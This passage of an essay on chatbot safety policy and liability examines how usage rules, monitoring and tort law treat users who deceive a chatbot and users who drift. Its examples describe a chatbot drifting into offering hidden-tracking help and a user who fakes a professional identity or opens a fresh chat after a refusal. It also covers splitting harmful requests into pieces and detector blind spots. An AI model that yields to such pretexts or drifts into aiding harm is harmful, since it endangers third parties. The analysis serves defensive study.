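Yao would also require developers to build agents that ask before taking high-risk actions, disclose uncertainty, periodically check that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. If a company's logs were missing or selective, a court could treat that as evidence of defective design, draw an inference against the company, or make it carry the burden of proof. This would go further than the federal rule on lost records, which doesn't require a company to create records. Yao acknowledges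 that the company most likely to be liable also controls the main evidence, and that nobody has tested the proposal against court decisions.

Ruth's case is a difficult test because she authorised nothing specific after the hiking trip. Her log begins with a goal, sharing locations on the trail, and continues with three weeks of conversation with no stated purpose. Nothing connects the hike to a hidden app, so the chatbot's offer looks like autonomous drift, and the developer would be liable for it. That seems fair as far as the offer is concerned.

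But the offer doesn't harm Ruth's husband until she installs the app. At that step she is following an AI system's advice, and Yao's rule for advice would make her partly responsible if she ignored an obvious reason to doubt it. Her liability would then end at one step and return at the next, and Yao gives no method for dividing her husband's loss between the two steps. Yao's companion-chatbot example avoids this problem by assuming that the user neither asked for the harmful content nor reinforced it. Real logs, including Adam Raine's, rarely fit that assumption neatly.

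The classification also depends on how a court describes Ruth's goal. If her goal by the third week was to find out where her husband went at night, the app was an unauthorised means to her own end, which Yao would treat as joint planning instead of drift. An agent's permissions and declared subgoals might help a court decide how to describe a user's goal, but an ordinary chat has neither.

Colin's case shows that a court can't always avoid the question of intent. The goal in his log is to train police officers, and a demonstration of stalking software fits that goal, so on a literal reading the conversation stayed within the authorised undertaking. To see what went wrong, the court would have to find that Colin's story was false and that he knew it. Yao's own rules also sometimes depend on mental states, because a user's share of the fault can rise if they knowingly gave an agent broad authority.

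Yao's approach suits agents better than chatbots, since an agent's log can record approvals, permissions and each action the agent took. A court can still apply the approach to a chat log to find the message that first introduced the dangerous step. In Ruth's log, that message is the chatbot's offer to help her set up the app, and a court could establish that without deciding what she was thinking.

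## Should usage rules and model behaviour depend on the user's apparent intent?

A court can spend months examining a chat log, but a chatbot has to answer Colin within seconds, under rules its developer wrote in advance. The developer's usage rules cover what people may do with the product, and separate documents describe how the developer wants the model to respond.

### What users may not do

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". This ban, like the one in the company's usage policies, applies regardless of why the user wants the output. Anthropic's ban covers only intentional bypassing, so it does not apply to someone who gets past a guardrail by accident.

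Ruth has not circumvented anything, but another of OpenAI's terms is harsher on her. It makes users "responsible for Content", which it defines to include both the user's input and the model's output. Read literally, the term makes her answerable to OpenAI for instructions she never asked for.

Neither OpenAI document forbids lying to the chatbot in itself. The terms require accurate information from anyone registering an account, and the usage policies ban using the service to deceive people. A lie to the model therefore matters mainly if it amounts to circumvention. This seems sensible, since people sometimes tell a chatbot harmless lies, such as saying that their own rash is a friend's. Colin lied after a refusal, so his lie clearly counts as circumvention. If he had claimed in his first message that he trained police officers, he could say that he had never met a safeguard, though he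 might have lied because he expected one.

### What the companies want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public description of how its models should behave, says the model should refuse to help users who "indicate illicit intent", even if it would give the same information in another context. For example, the model should calculate the volume of "a spherical bomb with radius 1 meter" for someone who merely asks, but refuse if the user says he is building the bomb and wants to buy enough explosives. The formula is in any geometry textbook, so refusing does not keep it from him. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

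When intent is unclear and nothing else rules out an answer, the model should typically "assume best intentions" and comply. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. The Raine family criticises similar instructions, but there is a case for not asking, since the question may make honest users feel accused and dishonest users will simply say whatever gets them an answer. The same version has a separate rule for suicide. If someone writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, the model should respond to the danger even though they haven't said what they intend.

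OpenAI has treated possible lies about the user's identity in different ways. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first draft in 2024, a self-described shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods, and the ideal reply lists them. If a thief exploits such an answer, OpenAI calls it "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the account. In the October 2025 version, a man asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate, and the model should decline to tailor its persuasion to him. Otherwise, OpenAI notes, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The rules on restricted and sensitive content go further and allow no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate.

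OpenAI revised its Model Spec in August 2026 and again on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and "faithfulness to human intent". Intent here means what a person is trying to achieve, not how guilty they are. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the older examples are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's aims. They are a less certain guide to how its models behave, because OpenAI cautions that the models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs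 Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar view of stated intent. Claude should help someone reset a bank password, but not someone who wants to reset their grandmother's password to steal from her. Claude can answer questions about drug doses more fully when there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, but Anthropic warns that people pose as professionals to jailbreak the model. An earlier version of this guidance, which became public in late 2025, also said that a user who supplies false context is at least partly responsible for any harm.

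That seems right as a judgment on Colin, but it is less useful for deciding what the model should say to him, because his former girlfriend is in the same danger however much he is to blame. A developer that knows people lie about their jobs has to account for those lies when deciding how the model should reply.

### Judging the output instead

A model could infer what the user intends, then help people who seem honest and refuse people who don't. But a persuasive liar would then get help that an awkward, honest person would be refused. The model would also have to judge people's character. OpenAI raises a related concern in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it writes that having models choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society would put OpenAI "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

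The alternative is to judge the reply rather than the user's intent, and give as much help as would be safe whoever was asking. OpenAI adopted a version of this, called safe completion, for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* introduces it with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained to sort prompts into acceptable and unacceptable either answers in full or refuses, depending on the intent it infers. A model trained on safe completions can explain the general principles and refer the user to the manufacturer's instructions, but leave out details that would help a bomb-maker.

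*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the accompanying research paper, describes two stages of training. The model first learns to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies. It then practises answering and receives a reward for each answer based on both safety and helpfulness. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative, as well as doing what the user asked. The training penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity.

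In effect, the reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. In an invented example, full instructions for a detonator score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, so the reward is 0.2. A safe explanation that meets part of the user's need gets a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favours safe, useful answers over bare refusals such as "I can't help with that".

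In controlled experiments, the researchers compared models that had received the new safety training with models trained to refuse. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. The prompts ranged from plainly innocent to plainly malicious, with dual-use questions like the firework one in between. Human and automated graders judged the answers. The new models were safer on dual-use prompts and substantially more helpful, and their remaining mistakes were less severe.

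The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those models differed in many ways besides their safety training. OpenAI also wrote the policies that defined a safe answer. The main gains were on dual-use prompts, so they are weak evidence about a conversation like Ruth's, where the danger came from three weeks of agreement.

OpenAI continued to consider intent. Its October 2025 guidance includes a safe completion in which the model declines to explain how to build a remotely detonated bomb and offers to discuss remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. But the guidance also keeps the bomb-volume rule and counts it as a violation if the model refuses to help with the bomb and then gives the sphere's volume. Since then, the company has trained ChatGPT to consider signs of harmful intent from earlier in a conversation.

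*ALTSTEER* (2026) also combines the approaches. It doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but it adds an explanation and a constructive alternative to the refusals. A refused user learns more from such a reply, although an honest professional whose request is refused still doesn't get the answer.

### One reply for everyone who sends the message

Claude usually can't verify who a user is, so Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send the same message and choose the reply that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would cause harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage.

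The reasoning is easy to write down. Let *p* be the share of senders who would misuse a full answer. Let *B* be what each honest sender gains from a full answer over a safe partial one, and *H* the extra harm to expect from each of the others. A full answer is better if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*

| Expected harm per misuser, compared with benefit per honest sender | Full answer is better if misusers are fewer than |
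|---|---|
| Equal | 50% of senders |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times as large | about one in a million |

*H* depends on what the answer adds. If the information is on the first page of search results, withholding it prevents little harm, so the model can answer even when many senders look suspicious.

The formula also shows how much an unverified claim should count. Suppose 100 people ask for Colin's demonstration and say they train police officers; 98 are telling the truth and two are stalkers. If each stalker does 20 times as much harm as each trainer gains, the limit is just under 5%, and the model should give the demonstration. But then word spreads that the claim works, and 20 more stalkers start using it. Now 22 of the 120 senders are stalkers, about 18%, and the same reply does more harm than good. The developer therefore has to estimate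 *p* assuming that people know how the model responds. OpenAI's reason for refusing tailored political persuasion is an informal version of this argument.

Apparent bad intent deserves more weight than apparent good intent. Few people gain anything by pretending to be criminals, so a stated plan to hurt someone is a fair reason to give less help, even though some people who state one are joking or writing fiction. A claim of good intent is weaker evidence because anyone can pretend to be a nurse. A deployer can make such claims harder to fake, and so lower *p*, by checking credentials, for example by offering a drug-information tool only to hospital staff.

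### Who gets the wrong answer?

| User | If the model judges intent | If the model judges the output |
|---|---|---|
| Colin, posing as a police trainer | Wrongly helped if his story is convincing | Learns how to detect a tracking app, not how to hide one |
| A real police trainer | Helped if the model believes him, wrongly refused if not | Gets help with detection, but not the demonstration |
| Ruth, who has asked for nothing | Wrongly helped, because nothing about her looks malicious | Gets no offer of a hidden app |
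| The man who says he is building a bomb and asks for a volume | Refused | Gets a number he could easily calculate |
| Someone who has lost their job and asks where to buy rope | Wrongly helped if the model looks only for malice | Wrongly helped if the model ignores the context |

Judging the output has its clearest advantage in Ruth's case. A model that checked only for malice would find none and have no reason to hold back. Instructions for secretly tracking an adult are dangerous whoever receives them, so a check on the output should stop the chatbot from offering them. Two of OpenAI's rules also address how the conversation reached that point. Under its October 2025 guidance, the model should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August change clarifying how models should handle "false or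 unsupported premises". Ruth's belief that her husband was hiding something was unsupported. If the chatbot had said so in the first week, it would have had less to build on in the third week.

This protection disadvantages honest professionals. *Useless but Safe?* found that, in simulated conversations, models met much more of a user's innocent need when the user explained it at the outset. A developer that stopped giving weight to reasons would take that benefit away from real nurses as well as impostors. A safe partial answer reduces the loss. The nurse writing a safety protocol could get the usual maximum doses, the early signs of poisoning and a referral to a poison centre, which may be most of what she needs. The police trainer may be worse off, because he wants the demonstration itself.

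Partial answers can also help people who intend harm. A stalker can learn something about where to hide a tracking app from advice on finding one, and OpenAI conceded a similar problem with its shoplifting tips. A patient attacker can also split a project into questions whose answers are each safe on their own. Checking one output at a time will miss this, so the model has to consider the whole conversation, and the developer may have to look across several accounts.

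The rope example needs context for a different reason. Most people can safely be told where to buy rope, but the same information could be more dangerous to this person. The model only has to detect that risk, not judge whether the person is guilty of anything. Adam Raine's claim that he was building a character called for similar treatment. His months of messages about wanting to die were enough reason to withhold the details, whether or not his claim seemed true.

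Apparent intent is most useful to a model as evidence of danger. It can justify a more careful reply than the output alone would require, but a convincing cover story shouldn't get a user help that would be seriously harmful in the wrong hands.

### When breaking the safeguard is the point

Good-faith testers don't fit this scheme, because they want to see the model give the wrong answer. The journalist who pretended to plan a mass shooting had to behave like an attacker to learn something the public had reason to know. A model that treats testers like everyone else is working properly, but it is harder to say whether the company should punish them afterwards.

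OpenAI's policies ban "unsolicited safety testing" but permit "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits meant to stop people from training rival models. The policies do not explain how to distinguish the two. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, but only for the approved use and conditions.

Companies do pay for some attacks on their models. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got one of its models to answer all ten of its test questions about biological and chemical dangers. Only vetted applicants who signed a non-disclosure agreement could take part. Such programmes find serious flaws in the areas a company chooses to examine. They are less likely to find flaws it would prefer not to publicise, and a programme about weapons won't show how the model treats a lonely user after three weeks of use.

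*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies commit to two protections for researchers. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Independent vetting would keep companies from choosing their own critics. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard legal safe harbour for companies to adopt.

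One objection is that attackers will call themselves researchers, as Colin called himself a trainer. Computer security has faced the same problem. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as hacking, but warned that claiming to do research would not protect people who look for flaws to extort the owners.

The objection is not strong, because a safe harbour doesn't make the model answer people who claim to be researchers. Colin would meet the same refusals as before, and at most might keep his account for longer while the company investigated. That is a real risk if he is dangerous, but the company can limit it with conditions that don't depend on knowing his intent. It can require testers to register beforehand, use their own accounts and devices, stop once they have shown the flaw, and report it promptly. It can also suspend access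 temporarily when somebody appears to be in danger. A tester who installs the app on another person's phone has broken the conditions, whatever they wrote on the registration form.

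## Should monitoring respond differently to attackers and to users who drift?

Besides relying on the model to reply well, developers scan conversations for danger, and may respond with a crisis message, a ban or a call to the police. If monitoring wrongly flags Ruth, she could lose her account or be visited by the police, which is worse than getting a bad answer because of a mistake by the model.

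### From a single message to an account

The simplest kind of monitoring scores each message separately. This takes little compute and works when a message is dangerous by itself, but each of Ruth's messages about her worries over her husband would pass. Scoring the whole conversation gives a better chance of detecting where it is heading. Some signs appear only across several chats on the same account. Colin was refused in one chat and gave his story about police training in another, so a program has to link the two to detect that he changed his story.

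OpenAI says its automated tools include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognises known files. Staff who review a flag can dismiss it, ban the user, or send the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. Users can appeal against a ban.

Critics complain that OpenAI's reviewers read both too little and too much. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies read conversations without consent. Other chats get little scrutiny. Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people use ChatGPT under corporate plans, whose terms largely keep OpenAI from seeing their chats.

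### A detector for slow attacks

In June 2026, Hu, Salih and colleagues at Zscaler, a computer security company, published a detector for attacks that unfold over many messages, in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. The program turns each message into a numerical summary and compares the summaries to see how the conversation develops. It can also go back to the exact words of any message. It then estimates the probability of an attack and flags the conversation if the estimate reaches 50%.

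The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. They labelled a conversation an attack if the chatbot produced harmful content because the user had manipulated it, and safe otherwise. They then tested the detector on another 14,038 conversations, 42% of which were attacks.

| System | Attacks caught | Safe conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The new detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
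| The same detector, averaging the messages instead of comparing them | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model | 78.3% | 5.8% |

Comparing messages clearly helps, but a version that relied only on those comparisons, without going back to the exact words, wrongly flagged 5.1% of safe conversations. Hu and colleagues found that it tended to mistake innocent instructional chats for attacks, so a harmless conversation can apparently follow the same pattern as an attack.

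That is a worry for drifting users, and the test provides little evidence about them. Its safe examples include real chats and harmless ones that the researchers generated to resemble attacks, such as very long conversations and discussions of computer security. No category consists of conversations in which users drifted into harm. The closest is probably a miscellaneous group of 79 short conversations, including some "empathetic dialogues". A few of the 2,800 real ChatGPT conversations in the test may contain drift by chance, but nobody counted them. Ruth's conversation would be labelled safe under the test's rule because she manipulated nobody, even though it ends with instructions for stalking.

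The design doesn't suit Ruth's case either. The detector reads only the latest 24 messages, which would no longer include the hiking trip. It also skips the chatbot's most recent reply, because it is designed to judge the user's latest request. In Ruth's chat that reply offers a hidden app, and the detector would not read the offer until she answered it. A detector for drift would have to examine the chatbot's messages as closely as the user's.

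### Why most alarms would be false

Even when a detector is accurate, most of its flags are wrong if what it looks for is rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a company scans 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is an attack. Its detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. Human reviewers then confirm 90% of the flagged attacks and mistakenly confirm 5% of the other flagged conversations.

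| Stage | Attacks | Other conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
| Detector flags | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Reviewers confirm | 855 | 500 | 63% |

More than nine in ten of the detector's flags are false alarms. Review greatly lowers the error rate, but if the company banned every user whose case the reviewers confirmed, more than a third of the bans would still be mistakes.

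The review would also take over 900 hours at five minutes per flag. ChatGPT processes more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to Mother Jones. Even at ten queries per conversation, that is a million conversations about every six minutes. A company of that size would have to flag far fewer conversations and accept missing more attacks.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. In Hu and colleagues' test, 96% of the detector's flags were right, but 42% of the conversations were attacks. If only 1 in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector would correctly flag 921 conversations per million and wrongly flag about 28,000, so about 3% of its flags would be right.

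Many of the people caught by mistake could be in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare cases are hard to measure.

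These are shares of users, not of conversations, so they can't be entered directly in the table. As a rough illustration, suppose a million conversations include one from each of 700 users with signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 with signs of suicidal planning. Their chats may be long and intense and keep returning to a dangerous subject. If the detector wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, it would flag 440 distressed people, nearly one for every two attackers. Nobody has published the real rate, and a company should measure it before punishing anyone based on such flags.

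### What each response assumes about the user

How sure a company needs to be before it acts on a flag depends on how much the response would hurt someone who didn't deserve it, and on what the response assumes about that person. A flag that is right 9% of the time is far too unreliable to justify calling the police, but it may be reliable enough to justify showing a helpline number.

| Response | What it assumes | What should justify it |
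|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | The session has been long | Time spent |
| Fresh context | The conversation has gone wrong | Signs of drift in the chatbot's replies |
| Crisis referral | The user may be in danger | A modest risk |
| Warning | The user may not see a danger or know a rule | A modest risk, if the wording doesn't accuse |
| Alert to a trusted contact | The user may need help from someone they chose | A serious risk |
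| Temporary suspension | Continued access may endanger someone | A serious risk |
| Permanent ban | The user knowingly broke the rules | Good evidence of knowing misuse |
| Report to police | The user may soon hurt someone badly | A credible risk of grave harm |

Only the permanent ban requires evidence of a guilty state of mind, because it is mainly a penalty. The other responses are meant to prevent harm, and it would be odd to withhold a crisis line from Ruth before establishing whether she meant the conversation to go where it did.

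A fresh context is the response that should differ most between the two users. Restarting Ruth's chatbot without its three weeks of agreeing with her would remove much of what sustains her suspicion. Colin has already opened a new chat himself, and it helped him because it contained no refusal. A developer can handle both cases by giving the model a fresh context while the monitoring system keeps its record of earlier chats. If the user is suicidal, the model also needs some of that record, which OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to provide.

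A warning that accused Ruth of trying to bypass a safeguard would make no sense to her, and could frighten a user who already believes that powerful people are watching. A warning that secretly tracking an adult is dangerous and often illegal would suit both her and Colin.

Alerts to other people are harder. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could be told when the user might need support. It already notifies parents in rare cases of apparent acute distress, without showing them the conversation. Alerting a contact whom an adult chose in advance is much less intrusive than a police visit. But Ruth's contact might well be her husband. An alert could help him support her, or it could reinforce her belief that he and the company are working together. The company would need to check the conversation for signs that the user fears the contact.

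A suspension based on risk also needs a way to end. If a user has done nothing wrong, the company should review the suspension when the danger seems to have passed, whereas a ban for deliberate misuse can reasonably last.

To report a user to the police, a company needs enough evidence that he may act violently, but it doesn't have to settle whether he is to blame. A user's plans are strong evidence of danger, but how he came to make them makes no difference to the person he might attack. A man whose chatbot has persuaded him that his mother is poisoning him may be as dangerous as one who tricked the chatbot into helping with a murder he had already decided on.

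### What OpenAI saw before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed her mother and half-brother at home on 10 February 2026, then five students and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

According to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. The magazine article about the shooter's chats also claimed that she had sought advice about mass-killing scenarios targeting a real shopping mall, according to *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

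OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of the company, wrote that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes later allegations that ChatGPT engaged in violent fantasies with the shooter and gave her practical help in the months before the attack.

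On the published facts, she had broken the rule she was banned for breaking, but the ban did little to reduce the risk. A Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that it looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk and leave the person to "go use some alternative chatbot". Because a banned user may just continue the conversation where nobody is watching, a company that bans someone for planning violence should separately assess whether that person is still dangerous.

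In thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026, the victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was false and that public relations played no part in such decisions. British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI over the failure to notify the police, according to the Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

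Nobody can know whether a report from OpenAI to the police would have saved eight lives. According to Mother Jones, the police already knew the shooter. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire. At one point they had also confiscated guns there and later returned them, but she used different guns in the shooting. Doctors had also hospitalised her involuntarily. A report from OpenAI would have given the police evidence of a specific interest in mass killing, which might have changed how they saw her history.

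### How the threshold changed

In its August 2025 policy, OpenAI said it "may" refer a case to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it said it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The change in what counts as evidence is more important. O'Leary wrote that a case can now meet the criteria even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under these criteria.

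She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so it is unclear whether they were in force before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect, having received no answer to similar questions the day before the letter. The date matters because a looser threshold can't protect anyone from a user the company has already reviewed and banned, unless the company applies it to old cases. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reported that the province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

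Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises further changes that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will answer more cautiously if recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI is working to apply the same limits to users it believes are under 18, with or without warning signs. The company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence. None of these measures requires proof that the user tricked the model or means to hurt anyone. Ending a chat could backfire, since a lonely user may experience it as one more rejection, so it would be safer to offer human help at the same time.

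OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. The number could reflect a looser threshold, more violent users, better detection or simply more users. It also doesn't show how often the police found a real danger.

### Florida and Oregon

A second shooting shows why a detector for circumvention would not be enough. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court, and asked when the student union was busiest, according to Mother Jones. In the messages it describes, he doesn't trick the chatbot or push past a refusal. OpenAI says it identified his account after learning of the attack. Each question has an innocent explanation,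 and the warning sign is the combination, so a system would have had to look for risk across his conversations rather than for attempts to defeat a safeguard.

Oregon's lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026, is less useful as a further example. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no specific incident in the state had prompted it. The consumer-protection suit seeks at least $2 billion and makes the same main accusation as the earlier state suits. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also blames weak age checks and parental controls for the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia, so the suit partly relies on that case.

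One of Oregon's allegations is relevant to users who drift. The state says that a version of ChatGPT for teenagers failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In response to the state lawsuits, OpenAI has cited safeguards including parental controls and break reminders. A break reminder doesn't require the system to judge the user, so it is harmless to almost everyone, but it won't bring help to a child in danger. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could have alerted the parents, which would have been a suitable response, but its monitoring failed to trigger the alert.

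### The cost of reporting the wrong person

The screening example shows that each time the threshold is lowered to avoid missing another case like Tumbler Ridge, monitoring flags many more people who were angry, writing fiction or frightened by their own thoughts. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that the police don't always respond well even to accurate reports.

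A wrongful report to the police can do lasting damage to someone who is ill. Armed officers may arrive during a psychotic episode and confirm the person's belief that they are under surveillance. Other users may hear of it and stop confiding in the chatbot, giving it fewer chances to direct them to help. OpenAI's August 2025 policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. That seems right as a general rule, because a suicidal user needs care and usually threatens nobody else. But the policy is defensible only if there is some other response to the danger. Adam Raine's parents, for example, could not have received an alert from ChatGPT, because OpenAI introduced parental controls only after his death.

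Commentators disagree about who should set the threshold for reporting threats to others. Van Dort argues for a legal framework, which would at least stop each company from setting its own rule. Anthropic also reports users, and Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, writes that the company made two referrals within six weeks without having published a threshold. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, prioritizes openness about companies' practices over more reports to the police. A badly drafted duty to report could make matters worse, because companies penalized for silence but not for false alarms will report too much.

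Sending uncertain cases to threat assessment teams is a possible compromise. These teams combine mental health and police expertise, and gather information from schools, families and workplaces before deciding what to do. A chatbot company sees only what someone types, so it is poorly placed to judge whether a violent fantasy is a plan. A team could check the case without immediately sending officers, though the referral would still expose private conversations. Imminent threats should go straight to the police.

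*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027. To help readers judge the threshold, the report would need to give the number of accounts flagged, the share that reviewers dismissed, and what the police found after each referral. It would also need to say how many of the people OpenAI reported or banned turned out to need help.

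## Should developer liability depend on whether the user meant it?

A ban or a crisis referral does nothing for someone a chatbot has already helped injure. The liability rule determines who pays for that injury, and the available rules differ widely in how much weight they give the user's intent.

Two clear-cut versions of Howard's furnace conversation make a useful test. In the attack, he asks how to bypass the safety switch, the chatbot refuses, and he gets the instructions by falsely claiming to have worked as a heating technician for twenty years. In the drift, he tells no lies, and after three weeks of blaming the switch, the chatbot gives him the instructions without being asked. Either way, the gas costs Joan, his upstairs neighbour, $1,000,000, and Howard can't pay any of it.

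| Rule | What the developer pays after the attack | What it pays after the drift | What it has reason to spend money on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Its share, if it was careless about such tricks | Its share, if it was careless about long conversations | Precautions a court would expect, and proof of having taken them |
| Strict liability with a user-intent defence | Nothing, unless Joan can prove negligence as well | The whole loss, however careful it was | Preventing drift, and proving that users were attackers |
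| Strict liability without that defence | The whole loss | The whole loss | Any safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents, and refusing risky requests |
| A presumption of defect that the developer may rebut | Its share, if the chatbot clearly malfunctioned and the developer can't rebut the presumption | The same | Tests and logs that could show the product was safe |

Strict liability in this table means Joan doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. Existing product liability law is less strict, because a claimant has to show a defect.

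### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most scholars of AI liability want a stricter standard than negligence, but defends negligence with some changes. In one of the paper's arguments, a chatbot teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal cryptocurrency. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay, but it seems implausible that a developer should pay just because it released a chatbot that teaches well.

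Strict liability also makes a developer pay for all the harm its product does, although it collects only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan's example is a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose a full answer is worth $50 to each of 1,000 honest users, the company earns $1 from each of them, and one other user deliberately misuses the answer and causes $20,000 of harm. Honest users gain $50,000, so a court that weighed that benefit against the harm would probably find answering reasonable. Under strict liability without an intent defence, the developer earns about $1,000 and pays $20,000, so it has reason to refuse everyone.

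The best argument for a user-intent defence is that if developers didn't have to pay for harm caused by the one user who deliberately misuses their system, they could keep answering the thousand others who mean no harm.

Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse they could foresee. If a chatbot gives a user information that helps him kill himself, and the developer hadn't installed readily available monitoring that would have detected his distress, the family should have some chance of redress. Negligence law also gives companies a reason to match one another's safeguards. As Lawfare explains, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If most developers adopted a detector for drift, the rest would take a legal risk by going without one.

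Two of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical suicides show where strict liability might end. In one, the chatbot encourages the user to die or endorses his delusion that he must. In the other, a lawyer truthfully says that he is researching AI liability, discusses hypothetical cases with the chatbot, and uses what he learns to kill himself. Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that the first user's family should recover damages without proving that the developer was at fault, but can't believe that a court would hold the developer strictly liable for the second death. Neither man tricked the chatbot, and the difference between the cases lies in how it behaved.

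Ramakrishnan bases a presumption of carelessness on that difference. A claimant who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could decide whether to infer it. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful. Behaviour might count as a malfunction if it would be seriously unlawful for a human or violated a clear expectation of safety. Either version would help claimants who can't find an expert witness, since many specialists used to work for the big AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

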